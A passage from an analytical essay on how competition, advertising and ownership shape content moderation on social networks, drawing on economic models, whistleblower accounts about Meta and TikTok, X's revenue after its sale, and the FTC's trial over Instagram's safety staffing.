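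By contrast, Jiménez-Durán found earlier that reporting hateful replies kept their targets on Twitter for longer. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), moderation slightly raises advertising revenue. The reporting and browser extension findings are compatible because the extension hid toxic posts from onlookers, whereas the reports mainly helped the targets of abuse. To maximise revenue, a network might protect people from direct attacks while still showing hostile arguments to everyone else.

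Evidence on whether users ignore harm when they choose a network is weaker. In Jiménez-Durán's other experiment, people valued Twitter the same whatever he told them about its moderation. We would expect this of naive users, but also of users who had correctly concluded that the content did them little harm.

### Instagram Reels and TikTok

Insiders' accounts suggest that Meta relaxed its controls in response to a serious competitor, TikTok. The BBC's Marianna Spring and Mike Radford reported these accounts, from more than a dozen whistleblowers and other insiders, in a March 2026 article that MyJoyOnline reprinted. TikTok had grown very quickly during the pandemic, and in 2020 Meta launched a rival short-video service, Instagram Reels. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC that Reels launched without sufficient safeguards.

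According to another former senior employee, Meta assigned 700 staff to expanding Reels but refused its safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. Motyl said safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce a protective feature, and that those teams had reason to refuse because toxic material attracted more engagement. A former engineer said his team was working to reduce "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, until a senior vice-president ended the limits on it. The engineer said managers had attributed the change to the falling share price, and that Meta was losing to TikTok at the time.

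Motyl also gave the BBC an internal study of comments on Reels. The prevalence of bullying and harassment was 75% higher than on the main Instagram feed, that of hate speech was 19% higher, and that of violence and incitement was 7% higher.

Meta denied the claims. It said it had strict policies, had invested significantly in safety over the past decade and had introduced accounts with built-in protections for teenagers. It called any suggestion that it deliberately amplified harmful content for financial gain "wrong". TikTok, which faced separate accusations in the same report, called them "fabricated" and said it invested in technology to stop people from ever seeing harmful content.

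Testimony like this can show what managers ordered and what reasons they gave, which outsiders can't learn from published figures. The engineer's account is particularly relevant because he linked a change in policy to a particular rival. If his account is accurate, competition was at least one of the reasons Meta's managers gave for allowing more borderline content.

But nobody inside Meta could observe what the company would have done without TikTok. The figures on comments compare two parts of Instagram, not Instagram before and after TikTok's rise, so they don't settle the question either. Reels was new, and short videos from strangers may attract more hostile comments than photographs from friends. The 700 growth staff and the 12 refused safety positions are hard to interpret without knowing how many people already worked on safety. People who speak to journalists may also have had worse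 experiences than colleagues who stay silent.

A company may also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to competition. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a jury that the company put profits ahead of safety by focusing on how often and for how long people used its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). A monopolist that sold advertising would have the same motive. A member of TikTok's safety team showed the BBC cases in which complaints involving politicians ranked above reports from teenagers. He thought the company wanted to stay on good terms with governments that might regulate or ban it. TikTok denied putting political content ahead of young people's safety.

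Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation system until 2024, said he saw more borderline content as the company adjusted the system almost weekly to gain market share. TikTok and Meta may therefore both have relaxed their standards while competing for the same users. In terms of Banchio and colleagues' model, this looks more like competing for naive users than trying to keep rational ones, but the insiders' accounts can't show how many users were of either kind. A stronger test would compare harmful content on Instagram in countries with and without TikTok, before and after Reels launched.

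### Entrants with looser or stricter rules

New networks can also use their rules to attract users. The founders of Gab and Parler advertised fewer restrictions on speech than the large networks imposed, while Bluesky and several other services tried to draw people away from Twitter. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) studies when such an entrant can succeed.

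Their model places all posts on a line, which might run from the political left to the right. Each person posts from one point and likes posts within a certain range. People join a network if they like a large enough fraction of what others post there, and the network can ban everyone who posts outside a range it chooses. The network benefits from some moderation, because a few people whom everyone else finds intolerable could otherwise drive the rest away.

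An entrant can turn this sensible policy into a weakness. In one of the paper's examples, people stay only if they like at least half of the posts. 5% of users are at one end of the line and 10% are at the other. If the network sets no rules, the 10% leave because they dislike too much of what they see. The network therefore bans the 5% and keeps the remaining 95%.

Then a rival opens with no rules, and the banned 5% join it. The people closest to them on the line like everything on the new network but not everything on the old one, so they move too. Their move attracts the next group along, and so on, until the original network has only the 10% at the far end. To prevent this, it would have to set no rules from the start and accept the loss of that 10%, so the threat of entry makes moderation unprofitable.

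In another example, almost all the incumbent's users belong to a large central group who want to see posts mainly from each other. None of them would be the first to move to a new network, because they would find only posts they dislike there. The incumbent can therefore ban people on the fringes, or leave them alone, without losing anyone else. Whether a ban ruins a network thus depends on who would follow the banned users. These examples are constructed, and Dwork and colleagues do not estimate how common either situation is.

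Sasaki and Langbort (2024) derive how strict a popular network can be in *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*. In their model, a news source wants people to believe a claim whether or not it is true. The popular network limits how often the source may lie, while a smaller rival sets no limit. The source can obey the limit or move to the rival with some of its followers. If the claim is true with probability *m* and the source lies in a fraction *b* of the cases when it is false, then

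people persuaded = [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*] × people reached

Suppose the claim is true 20% of the time, and people stop believing the source if it lies in more than half of the cases when the claim is false. The source could reach 100 people on the popular network or 60 on the rival. On the rival, it would lie as often as it could while still being believed, and would persuade (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 60 = 36 people on average. To keep the source, the popular network must let it persuade at least as many. The strictest limit that does so allows lies in 20% of the cases when the claim is false, because (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) × 100 = 36.

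If only 30 people would follow the source to the rival network, it would persuade 18 there. It could persuade 20 by staying and never lying, so the popular network can ban lies completely without losing the source. If all 100 would follow, the popular network can't set a limit that reduces lying without driving the source away.

In this model, one strong rival limits the popular network's moderation more than several weak ones do, because followers scattered across many services are worth less to the source. The network can also enforce its rules without losing users if they can multi-home, following the source elsewhere while keeping their accounts. Sasaki and Langbort add that this advantage shrinks when people have limited time to divide between services. The model leaves out advertisers who prefer stricter rules, and their influence could make moderation easier to sustain.

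### Where banned users go

A ban's effect outside the network that imposes it depends on how much activity moves to other networks. Dwork and colleagues summarise studies whose results appear to conflict. People banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic after moving to Gab, but communities that Reddit and YouTube removed appear to have shrunk overall.

A ban can reduce the total amount of abuse and still leave a more extreme group if only the most committed members move to another service. Suppose that a network bans 10,000 people who each write one abusive post a day. If 2,000 of them move and start writing two a day, while the rest stop, the total falls from 10,000 posts to 4,000, even though the average member of the group is twice as abusive as before. The group may also have fewer outsiders to challenge it on the new service.

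These studies are observational. Networks choose which groups to ban and when, often after a scandal or a surge of activity, and a group's activity might have changed without the ban. Researchers who follow only the people who moved will miss those who stopped posting and overstate how much abuse the ban displaced.

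## Advertisers' demand for moderation

A network that moderates strictly may lose users to a laxer rival, but it can gain advertisers, because companies don't want their brands to appear beside racist or violent posts. Advertisers supply most of the money on a free service, and they can leave more easily than users, who have friends on the network. Networks therefore have a reason to remove harmful content that embarrasses brands.

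### Brand safety and audience size

Madio and Quinn, in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model a network that is free to users and sells advertising. It chooses the price of an advertisement and the share *m* of unsafe content to remove. Unsafe content here means material that is not clearly illegal but that brands want to avoid. Each user gets a benefit of

*u* + *w* × (1 − *m*) − *g* × *a*

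where *u* is the value of the safe content, *a* is the number of advertisements and *g* is the annoyance each one causes. The value of unsafe content to users, *w*, is positive if they enjoy it and negative if they dislike it. Each advertiser gets

*r* × *n* − *b* × (1 − *m*) − price

where *n* is the number of users, *r* is what each user is worth to the advertiser and *b* is the damage that unsafe content does to its brand.

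Stricter moderation reduces the damage to brands, which Madio and Quinn call the brand-safety effect, and changes the size of the audience, which they call the eyeball effect. If users dislike unsafe content, both effects attract advertisers. If users enjoy it, moderation drives some users away, and in the simplest version of the model the network moderates only if *b* is greater than *r* × *w*. Tumblr, a blogging network, banned pornography in 2018, partly to keep it away from advertisements, and then lost nearly 30% of its traffic.

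A network can remove less unsafe content when advertisers are more sensitive to it. With one set of the paper's illustrative values, the network removes 7% of unsafe content when advertisers' sensitivity, *b*, is 0.2, 13% when it is 0.5, but 10% when it is 0.7. At 0.7, so few advertisers want to use the network that extra moderation brings in little money. If moderation is cheap enough, the share removed keeps rising, from 18% to 67% over the same range.

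The most profitable amount of moderation also differs from the amount that would be best for users, advertisers and the network together. When users strongly dislike unsafe content, the network removes too little of it, because it doesn't charge users and so earns nothing directly from sparing them that content. When users hardly care but unsafe content would badly hurt brands, the network removes too much, because the cleaner setting attracts more advertisements, which annoy users. This calculation leaves out harm to people who are neither users nor advertisers, which would justify stricter moderation in both cases.

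### Two networks competing for users

Madio and Quinn then add a second, identical network. Each user joins only one, while advertisers can buy space on both. Competition becomes fiercer as users come to see the networks as closer substitutes. It leads to more moderation only if

−*w* > *g* × *b* / 2

so it isn't enough for users to dislike unsafe content a little. Their dislike has to outweigh the annoyance of the extra advertisements that a cleaner network attracts. The table shows what the model's equations give for *r* = 0.9, *g* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and fairly cheap moderation, when the measure of how different the networks seem to users falls from 1 to 0.25.

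| Users' attitude to unsafe content | Share removed under weak competition | Share removed under strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy it slightly (*w* = 0.05) | 11% | 8% |
| Don't care (*w* = 0) | 13% | 11% |
| Dislike it strongly (*w* = −0.2) | 18% | 23% |

Users in the middle row do not object to moderation, but they will move to a rival with fewer advertisements. Each network therefore limits its advertising, and with fewer advertisements to sell, it has less reason to make itself attractive to brands.

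In the model, networks compete for users but not for advertising budgets, because an advertiser's spending on one network doesn't reduce its spending on the other. This may make the model too pessimistic about competition. In practice, a brand that leaves one network may spend the money on a cleaner rival, which rewards the rival for its moderation. Competition for advertising budgets is more likely to favour safety than competition for users.

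### Subscriptions

A network that charges users has no advertisers to satisfy, but it can charge more if people find its content pleasant. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, compare charging users with selling ads. They rank people from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. They assume that everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own, and that the most extreme people get the most out of posting. They also assume that advertisers pay a fixed amount per user regardless of content, so a network funded by ads moderates only to enlarge its audience.

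Suppose reading agreeable posts is worth 0.24 to each person and posting is worth little. The advertising network then bans the most extreme 31% of people and keeps everyone else. The subscription network bans 60% and charges the rest 0.16 each. It has fewer users, but they will pay for a feed that offends them less.

The result reverses if posting is worth more, say 0.5 for the most extreme person. The advertising network bans the same 31%. The subscription network now bans nobody and charges about 0.35, which only the most extreme 29% of people will pay. Advertising therefore makes some moderation more likely, while subscriptions can produce either a very strict network or an unmoderated one.

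Liu and colleagues checked this against the written rules of 103 social networks. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Networks funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules than the other subscription networks. These are correlations, and a written rule may go unenforced. The published version of the paper, *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (2022), adds that an advertising network may not profit from more accurate detection, because the extreme users it misses still count as part of the audience it sells. The model has a single network, so it can't show how competition would change any of this.

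### X after its sale

After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, the company cut its moderation sharply. This is the best-known test of whether customers punish a network for moderating less. It can show how strongly advertisers and users react to weaker moderation when they have alternatives. But because the company's owner changed, rather than the competition it faced, it can't show whether more rivals would have led the company to moderate more.

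Most of the company's workers, including many trust and safety staff, resigned or were laid off, and the company disbanded its outside safety advisory council. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), the new leadership also relaxed enforcement of the rules.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured hate speech on the platform from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected English posts containing slurs during short, randomly chosen periods each day, and used a program to discard those that were not hostile. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful. The estimated number of hateful posts rose from 2,179 per week before Musk bought the platform to 3,246 per week afterward, an increase of about 50%, while posts overall increased by 8%. Posts with transphobic slurs more than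 tripled.

The increase began shortly before Musk took over, so the staff cuts can't have started it. They may have helped to sustain it, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of other changes, and Hickey and colleagues make no causal claim. A controversy over a beer advertisement also caused a large spike in April 2023. Leaving out the worst week reduces the increase to 44%.

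Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were falling. X's stated policy was to leave more of it up but show it to fewer people, so a rise in hateful posts doesn't prove him wrong. If the number of hateful posts rises by half, total views still fall as long as views per post drop by more than a third.

The researchers had no data on views from before the sale, so they used likes, which tracked views fairly well in 2023. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, and likes per post rose from 2.4 to 2.7. These increases are evidence against Musk's claim but don't disprove it. If X began showing hateful posts mainly to people who agreed with them, a post could have received more likes from fewer views. X may also have used a different definition of hate speech, since it treats "cisgender", a term for people who are not transgender, as a slur.

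### How advertisers and users responded

GroupM, the world's biggest buyer of advertising space, labelled Twitter "high-risk" within weeks of its sale to Elon Musk, and several luxury brands paused their spending or left. Twitter had earned $4.51 billion from advertising in 2021, according to Reuters' *X to report first annual ad revenue growth since Musk's takeover* (2025). That fell to $2.3 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, according to company figures reported by AdExchanger (2026). Digiday's *X's advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* notes that X blamed the 2024 fall on the loss of advertising partners. In Britain, X's revenue fell from $282.9 million in 2022 to $39.8 million in 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

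X has not regained the lost advertising revenue. The research firm Emarketer predicted growth of 16.5% for 2025, according to Raw Story's *Market tracker expects brands' fear of Musk to boost X ad revenue*. Revenue rose by $116 million, or about 7%, which left it 60% below its 2021 level. Techdirt's *SpaceX's Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter's Ad Business* reports that it then fell from $870 million in the first half of 2025 to $710 million in the first half of 2026. X attributed the drop to a change of advertising system. The decline slowed from about 23% in the first quarter to 14% in the second, judging by the second-quarter figures in Bell (2026), *We just got our first real look at how small X's ad business is*.

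Some advertisers objected to Musk himself, and others disliked X's new advertising policies, so moderation may explain only part of the lost revenue. But the cuts could have been expensive even if that part was small. In 2019 Facebook's chief executive said the company would spend 5% of its revenue on moderation. The same share of Twitter's 2021 advertising revenue would have been about $225 million. If weaker moderation caused only a tenth of the $2.7 billion difference between 2021 and 2025, it cost X about $270 million a year in revenue. Lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit, but on these rough figures the savings are unlikely to have covered the loss.

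When X recovered slightly in 2025, Emarketer's analyst thought it might be benefiting from Meta's decision to relax its own moderation. If so, advertisers' power to punish one network depends on the availability of a better-moderated rival, and that power weakens when a large rival also loosens its rules.

Evidence about users is thinner. Some moved to Mastodon, Bluesky or Meta's network Threads, which had 150 million daily users by November 2025, according to eMarketer's *Twitter Trends & Statistics*. That figure doesn't show how many people left X, because Meta could promote Threads to everyone on Instagram and many people use both Threads and X. The 8% rise in ordinary posts suggests no mass departure in the first months, although automated accounts may have written some of them. X's owner, SpaceX, now publishes a combined count of accounts on X and its chatbot Grok. This count may also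 include bots, so it is a poor measure of how many people stayed.

Musk had planned to depend less on advertisers. In his pitch to investors, he forecast 69 million subscribers to the paid version of Twitter by 2025, but X had 4.4 million in March 2026, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy* (2026). Competition puts little pressure on an owner who has aims other than profit, because he can keep a lax policy that loses money if he is willing to bear the losses.

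### Scam advertising on Meta

Brands press social networks to remove content that embarrasses them. They have much less influence when the harmful content is itself advertising, because removing it costs the network a paying customer. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta said the estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud.

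According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the systems correctly estimated a 90% chance for each of 100 advertisers, about 90 would be frauds, and Meta would ban none of them. It charged such advertisers higher prices instead, which deterred some but earned more from those who stayed.

A threshold like this implies a view about the cost of mistakes. Let *K* be the cost to the company of keeping a fraudster and *B* the cost of banning an honest advertiser. Banning someone who is fraudulent with probability *q* makes sense if

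*q* × *K* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when *B* is 19 times *K*. If Meta set the threshold to minimise its own costs, it judged that losing one honest advertiser would cost it as much as keeping 19 fraudulent ones. Counting the victims' losses would justify a much lower threshold, but most of those losses don't appear in Meta's accounts.

The limit on enforcement costing more than 0.15% of revenue supports the same conclusion, though Meta denies that it was a hard limit. Removing scams might also have cost less than the 10% figure suggests. Suppose a fraudster bids $5 for an advertising slot, two honest companies bid $4 and $3, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The fraudster wins and pays $4. Without the fraudster, the $4 bidder wins and pays $3, so the network loses only $1. Honest advertisers as a group would gain from the removal, since fraudulent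 bids make them pay more or lose slots.

### Why rivalry with Google did not prevent this

An internal Meta review concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. The two companies compete for the same advertising budgets, so honest advertisers could in principle punish Meta by moving to Google, but several features of the market make this unlikely.

Most large advertisers use both companies, because people search on Google and see friends' posts on Facebook. A shoe company that left Facebook would lose customers it could not fully replace through search. Its brand also suffers little from a scam elsewhere in the feed, so in Madio and Quinn's terms *b* is small. Until Reuters published the documents, advertisers could not know how Meta's staff thought the company's controls compared with Google's.

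Users were no more able to switch. Someone who loses money to a fake investment advertisement on Facebook can't get Facebook's social network from Google, and may never learn that Google had stricter checks.

Fraudsters, by contrast, can switch platforms easily and have good reason to compare them. If Google tightens its checks, some will move their spending to Meta, which then earns more from scams without changing anything. Competition for these customers rewards the laxer company. This is an inference from the incentives, since the documents don't measure how many fraudsters moved. The documents also cover only two very large companies, and don't show what would happen in a market with more competitors.

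### Limits on joint action by advertisers

When a single advertiser leaves a network, it gives up part of its audience and has little effect on the network's policy. A company that spent $10 million on Twitter ads in 2021 supplied about 0.2% of Twitter's advertising revenue. If its departure led to better moderation, every other advertiser would benefit without giving up anything. Advertisers therefore have more influence if they agree on common standards or buy through a large agency that advises many of them.

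American competition law limits how far advertisers can act together, whether by setting common standards or by boycotting a platform. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the industry's main forum for common standards, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, in 2019. The alliance gave its members shared definitions of harmful content. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott. The federation closed the alliance within days, saying that the case was draining its resources.

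In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic. The merged company had to agree not to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Clients can still decide where their advertisements appear. But the condition may discourage the company from avoiding networks with a lot of hate speech, because people often disagree about whether an objection is political or about brand safety.

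X also threatened to add companies to its lawsuit if they didn't advertise, according to Techdirt, a blog highly critical of Musk. By May 2026 a court had rejected X's antitrust claim. The ruling came too late to save the alliance, and it doesn't release Omnicom from its agreement with the commission.

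## Common ownership and the cost of safety teams

Much of the expense of catching abuse stays the same however many people use a service. This gives large companies a cost advantage, which is an argument for letting services merge. But a company that owns several popular services can neglect one and still keep some of the users who leave it. Meta and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued over both effects in 2025, at a trial about Meta's purchase of Instagram.

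### Economies of scale

Let *F* be the yearly cost of building detection systems, employing specialists such as child-safety investigators, and collecting the examples of abuse from which the systems learn. Let *v* be the cost of reviewing one user's posts and reports. With *n* users,

cost per user = *F* / *n* + *v*

Suppose *F* is $100 million and *v* is 10 cents. A service with a billion users pays 20 cents per user, while one with 50 million users pays $2.10 per user for the same protection. If the two merged and shared their systems, they would pay about 20 cents per user.

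A service's size can also determine whether a company builds a safety tool for it. If a tool costs $100 million a year and adds 20 cents of profit per user, only a service with at least 500 million users will build it. But once a company has built it for a large service, extending it to a small one costs little.

The savings have limits because each new language needs reviewers who understand it, and a system that detects abuse in written posts may miss it in live video.

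### Losing users to a sister service

If Instagram were independent, a user who quit because of harassment would cost it all the profit it earned from that person. Under Meta's ownership, some of those who quit Instagram will use Facebook more. Let *m*<sub>I</sub> be Instagram's profit per user, *m*<sub>F</sub> the extra profit from a user who moves to Facebook, and *d* the share of departing users who do so. Then

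Meta's loss per departing user = *m*<sub>I</sub> − *d* × *m*<sub>F</sub>

Suppose that Instagram earns $10 per user and Facebook earns $15. If 20% of the users who leave Instagram move to Facebook, Meta loses an average of $7 per departure instead of $10, so it has 30% less financial incentive to keep users by making Instagram safer. If two-thirds move to Facebook, Meta loses no revenue.

Common ownership can also favour safety when a measure drives users away, because some of them may move to the owner's other sites. If one company had owned both Facebook and the laxer sites that gained time in the experiment on hiding toxic posts, it would have recovered part of Facebook's loss. Common ownership therefore weakens both the incentive to adopt measures that users like and the incentive to avoid measures they dislike.

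An experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta, gives some idea of where people would go if they left a service. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), List recorded the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks. He then offered a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they reduced their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two-thirds. Those paid to use Instagram less moved the most time to YouTube, followed by Facebook, then TikTok. Meta would therefore have kept some of the time Instagram lost, but this ranking doesn't show how much. The experiment estimates a causal effect, but people who leave a service because it feels unsafe may choose differently from people paid to use it less.

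The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes a 2018 document in which Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, feared that Instagram's growth was causing the "network collapse" of Facebook, which he considered more engaging and more profitable. If he was right, Meta had a reason to hold Instagram back that an independent owner would not have had.

### Instagram's share of the staff

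The FTC sued Meta in 2020, claiming that it had illegally maintained a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Meta argued that the purchases had benefited users, and that Instagram had gained from Meta's expertise in "integrity", the company's term for dealing with harmful content and behaviour. The FTC replied that Meta had neglected this work on Instagram for years, citing testimony and internal documents that it had selected to support its case.

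Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram and left in 2018, testified for the FTC that Zuckerberg made the final hiring decisions himself, using a spreadsheet to decide "who got what", the news service MLex reported. Zuckerberg had promised to spend billions of dollars on trust and safety after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to *Instagram co founder zuckerberg saw us as a threat to facebook*, Systrom said that Instagram received "zero" of those resources, meaning no additional staff of its own. It did get access to a central team, which concentrated more on Facebook.

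Systrom had similar complaints about work other than safety. The Irish Times' *Instagram’s co-founder testifies Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg withheld resources* (2025) quotes a 2017 email in which he called it "unacceptable" that Instagram had received none of 300 new staff for video. This suggests that Meta was holding back Instagram in general, not only its safety work.

He also testified that when Instagram had a billion users it had 1,000 employees, while Facebook had 2.3 billion users and 35,000 employees. Facebook therefore had about 15 times as many employees per user. But the 35,000 probably included people whose work served both, such as engineers who ran shared systems, so the comparison overstates the gap.

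An internal document about integrity staff is more informative. According to the FTC, it put Instagram's staffing at roughly a sixth of Facebook's and called Instagram "understaffed". If that ratio applied when Instagram had a billion users, Instagram had about 38% as many integrity staff per user as Facebook. A smaller team could have been enough if Facebook's tools handled much of Instagram's integrity work, as economies of scale would predict. The staffing ratio alone therefore can't show whether Meta was efficient or neglectful.

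Documents from 2019 suggest that Meta neglected safety at Instagram. Guy Rosen, who ran Meta's central integrity team, wrote that Instagram's integrity work was "underfunded", that this was "deliberate", and that he had discussed it with Zuckerberg. Rosen said this was because Zuckerberg thought Instagram had "another year or two to catch up" (Chris May, 2025, *Facebook boosted stock price, underfunded Instagram integrity, US FTC says at trial*).

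According to another document, Zuckerberg told teams working on growth, integrity and video to keep Facebook as their main target, "even if there are low-hanging fruit in other apps". A company trying to prevent the most harm with a fixed number of staff would make the easiest safety improvements first, whichever app they were in. But the instruction also covered growth and video, so he may not have been thinking of safety improvements when he mentioned low-hanging fruit.

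An internal risk assessment from 2019 found that, over three months, Instagram's algorithms had recommended nearly two million children to accounts that Meta had identified as belonging to groomers, adults who win children's trust to abuse them. Children made up 27% of all the accounts recommended to groomers. These figures suggest that Instagram had urgent work for more staff, though they don't show how it would have performed as an independent company.

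At the trial, the FTC's lawyer contrasted the refusal to provide more staff with the $15 billion Meta spent buying back its own shares in 2017 and 2018. Meta could therefore have afforded a larger team, but competition might not have made it hire one, because a company under competitive pressure might have spent the money on growth. Rosen testified that the integrity teams had grown "almost as fast as we could", which would mean that recruitment, not money, was the constraint. That is hard to reconcile with his own description of Instagram's underfunding as deliberate.

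The best evidence about what an independent Instagram would have done is Systrom's behaviour at the time. In 2017 he wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg did not understand the urgency of Instagram's integrity problems, and asked them for examples to help him argue for more staff. This suggests he would have spent more on safety if he had controlled the budget. But he was asking a parent company for the staff, and at an independent Instagram he would have had to give up something else to pay for them.

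Meta's executives acknowledged that before 2017 the company had underinvested in integrity on all its services, including Facebook. Common ownership can account for the gap between Facebook and Instagram, since Meta could favour Facebook, but it can't explain why Meta spent too little on both.

### Meta's defence

Rosen said Meta had invested about $30 billion over the previous decade in writing and enforcing its rules, and about 40,000 people worked on safety and security across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. That spending averaged about $3 billion a year, compared with the $7.5 billion a year Meta spent on buybacks in 2017 and 2018.

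Neither total shows how much went to Instagram. The FTC objected that Meta had not divided the spending between its services and had supported the figures only with Rosen's testimony. It also argued that "safety and security" includes work other than integrity. These objections make the totals weak evidence that Instagram benefited from Meta's size, though they don't show that the totals are wrong.

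Meta's evidence on spam was more specific. Its lawyer played a video of a 2014 conference talk by Louis Brandy, who had spent several years building Facebook's defences against spam and abuse. Brandy called the purchase of Instagram a "supremely incredible test" for his team, which had been redesigning its tools to work on new products. By 2014, he said, the system was handling spam and abuse on both services "without much effort". This is the kind of saving we would expect if larger companies can share safety work across services, and Brandy described it years before the lawsuit. But he was describing his own team's work, and his talk covered only the first two years after the purchase, not the later period when Instagram was short of staff.

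Other tools took longer to reach Instagram. Meta began systematically measuring the prevalence of harmful content on Facebook in late 2017 but didn't do so for Instagram until 2021. In late 2024 it still had no prevalence figures for spam or child sexual exploitation on Instagram. Facebook's staff already knew how to make such estimates, so developing a method can't have been the main obstacle. But sharing a method doesn't remove the cost of sampling and labeling Instagram's own posts.

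The missing data also made it hard to test Meta's claim that it had made Instagram safer. For the few measures Meta tracked, the FTC found no improvement in several important areas between the first reports and the end of 2024, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content had risen since early 2021. Factors other than Meta's effort may also have affected these trends.

### Could an independent Instagram have had the same tools?

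Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Meta agreed to buy it. Meta had an enormous advantage in fixed costs over a firm that size. But Instagram was growing very quickly, so the relevant comparison is with the company it would have become on its own.

In 2018, Meta estimated that an independent Instagram would have had 300 to 400 million monthly users by then. The $100 million fixed cost in the earlier example would come to about 29 cents per user for a service with 350 million users, and about 3 cents per account across the 3.3 billion accounts that Facebook and Instagram had combined. Meta's cost would have been about a tenth of Instagram's, but the difference would have been only 26 cents per user. Whether Instagram could have afforded the higher cost depends on how quickly it would have earned advertising revenue. Systrom conceded that access to Meta's advertising system had helped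 Instagram make money faster.

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for the FTC that Meta's safety methods were not unique. Before Meta bought it, Instagram had human reviewers, automated detection and a way for users to report abuse. According to the FTC, it had turned down help from outside firms because Systrom thought it was "tackling the spam thing pretty well". McCoy said Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, X, Pinterest and Tumblr used similar techniques.

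These companies show that a service could obtain such tools without belonging to Meta. Most of them were much larger than Instagram was in 2012, however, so they are weaker evidence that a very small firm could have done the same. Another owner might also have given Instagram the scale, and the FTC noted that Google, Twitter and Apple were potential buyers.

The most detailed dispute concerned PhotoDNA, a tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse. Facebook used it before the purchase and Instagram did not. In a May 2014 email about PhotoDNA, an Instagram employee called Facebook "an industry leader in this area" and said Instagram could draw on its expertise in reviewing images. Judge James Boasberg told McCoy that the email seemed to contradict his argument. McCoy replied that Instagram could have obtained the tool for free.

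They were partly talking about different things. Instagram didn't need Meta to get the software, since the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation had told Instagram about the free technology before the purchase. But the email was also about experienced reviewers and industry contacts, which a small company doesn't get with the software. Meta also took almost two years after announcing the deal to integrate Instagram fully with PhotoDNA, so its ownership did not bring rapid protection.

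Each side could point to awkward statements by the other's witnesses. Meta's lawyer showed McCoy messages in which Systrom and his co-founder had praised Facebook's integrity and anti-spam systems. According to Chris May, McCoy acknowledged that the industry had no common standard for integrity and that he had never claimed Meta fell short of best practice. Zuckerberg testified that solving spam was "not rocket science", which weakens the argument that Instagram needed Meta to solve it.

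### What the court decided

The court ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). Judge Boasberg decided only which services Meta competed with and whether it had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. He found that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, which left Meta with about 30% of the time people spent in that market. Even without YouTube, Meta's share was 54% by the FTC expert's measure, which Boasberg considered too low for a monopoly.

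The US District Court for the District of Columbia also rejected the FTC's claims that Meta had made its services worse. The FTC had pointed to more ads, users' falling opinion of the company, and too few posts from friends. Judge Boasberg answered that the ads had become more relevant, that opinion surveys mainly reflected news coverage, and that people were posting less for their friends. None of the FTC's claims concerned spending on safety teams.

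Boasberg relied heavily on how people spent their time. In one experiment, Facebook showed some users 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer, and the time they spent on Facebook hardly changed. But harmful content can hold people's attention, so a service could become more dangerous without people spending less time on it, and this kind of evidence would not show the change.

The judge accepted that Meta's services might be worse than they would have been with more competition, even if they had improved, but said direct proof of this was "elusive". Because he found no monopoly, he didn't have to decide whether Meta's ownership had made Instagram safer. During the trial he had called the integrity dispute "an ancillary point". The judgment therefore contains no finding on whether competition improves safety.

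The ruling also did not settle how much competition Meta had faced when it made the staffing decisions. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly in 2025, and Boasberg acknowledged that Facebook and Instagram might have belonged to a narrower market in earlier years. But by 2019 Meta attributed almost a quarter of Instagram's loss of user time to TikTok. That same year, Rosen described the underfunding of Instagram's integrity team as deliberate. Growing competition for users' time had not been enough to make Meta staff the team adequately.

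Users' opinions may not have put much pressure on Meta either. The Cambridge Analytica scandal caused the largest fall ever in users' opinion of the company, but an internal study found that such opinions had no consistent effect on how much people posted or on advertising revenue. The FTC took users' continued activity as a sign that they had nowhere else to go. Boasberg thought surveys of users' opinions measured Meta's reputation rather than the quality of its services. Either way, Meta had less to lose from a safety scandal than the public reaction suggested.

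### Scale without a merger

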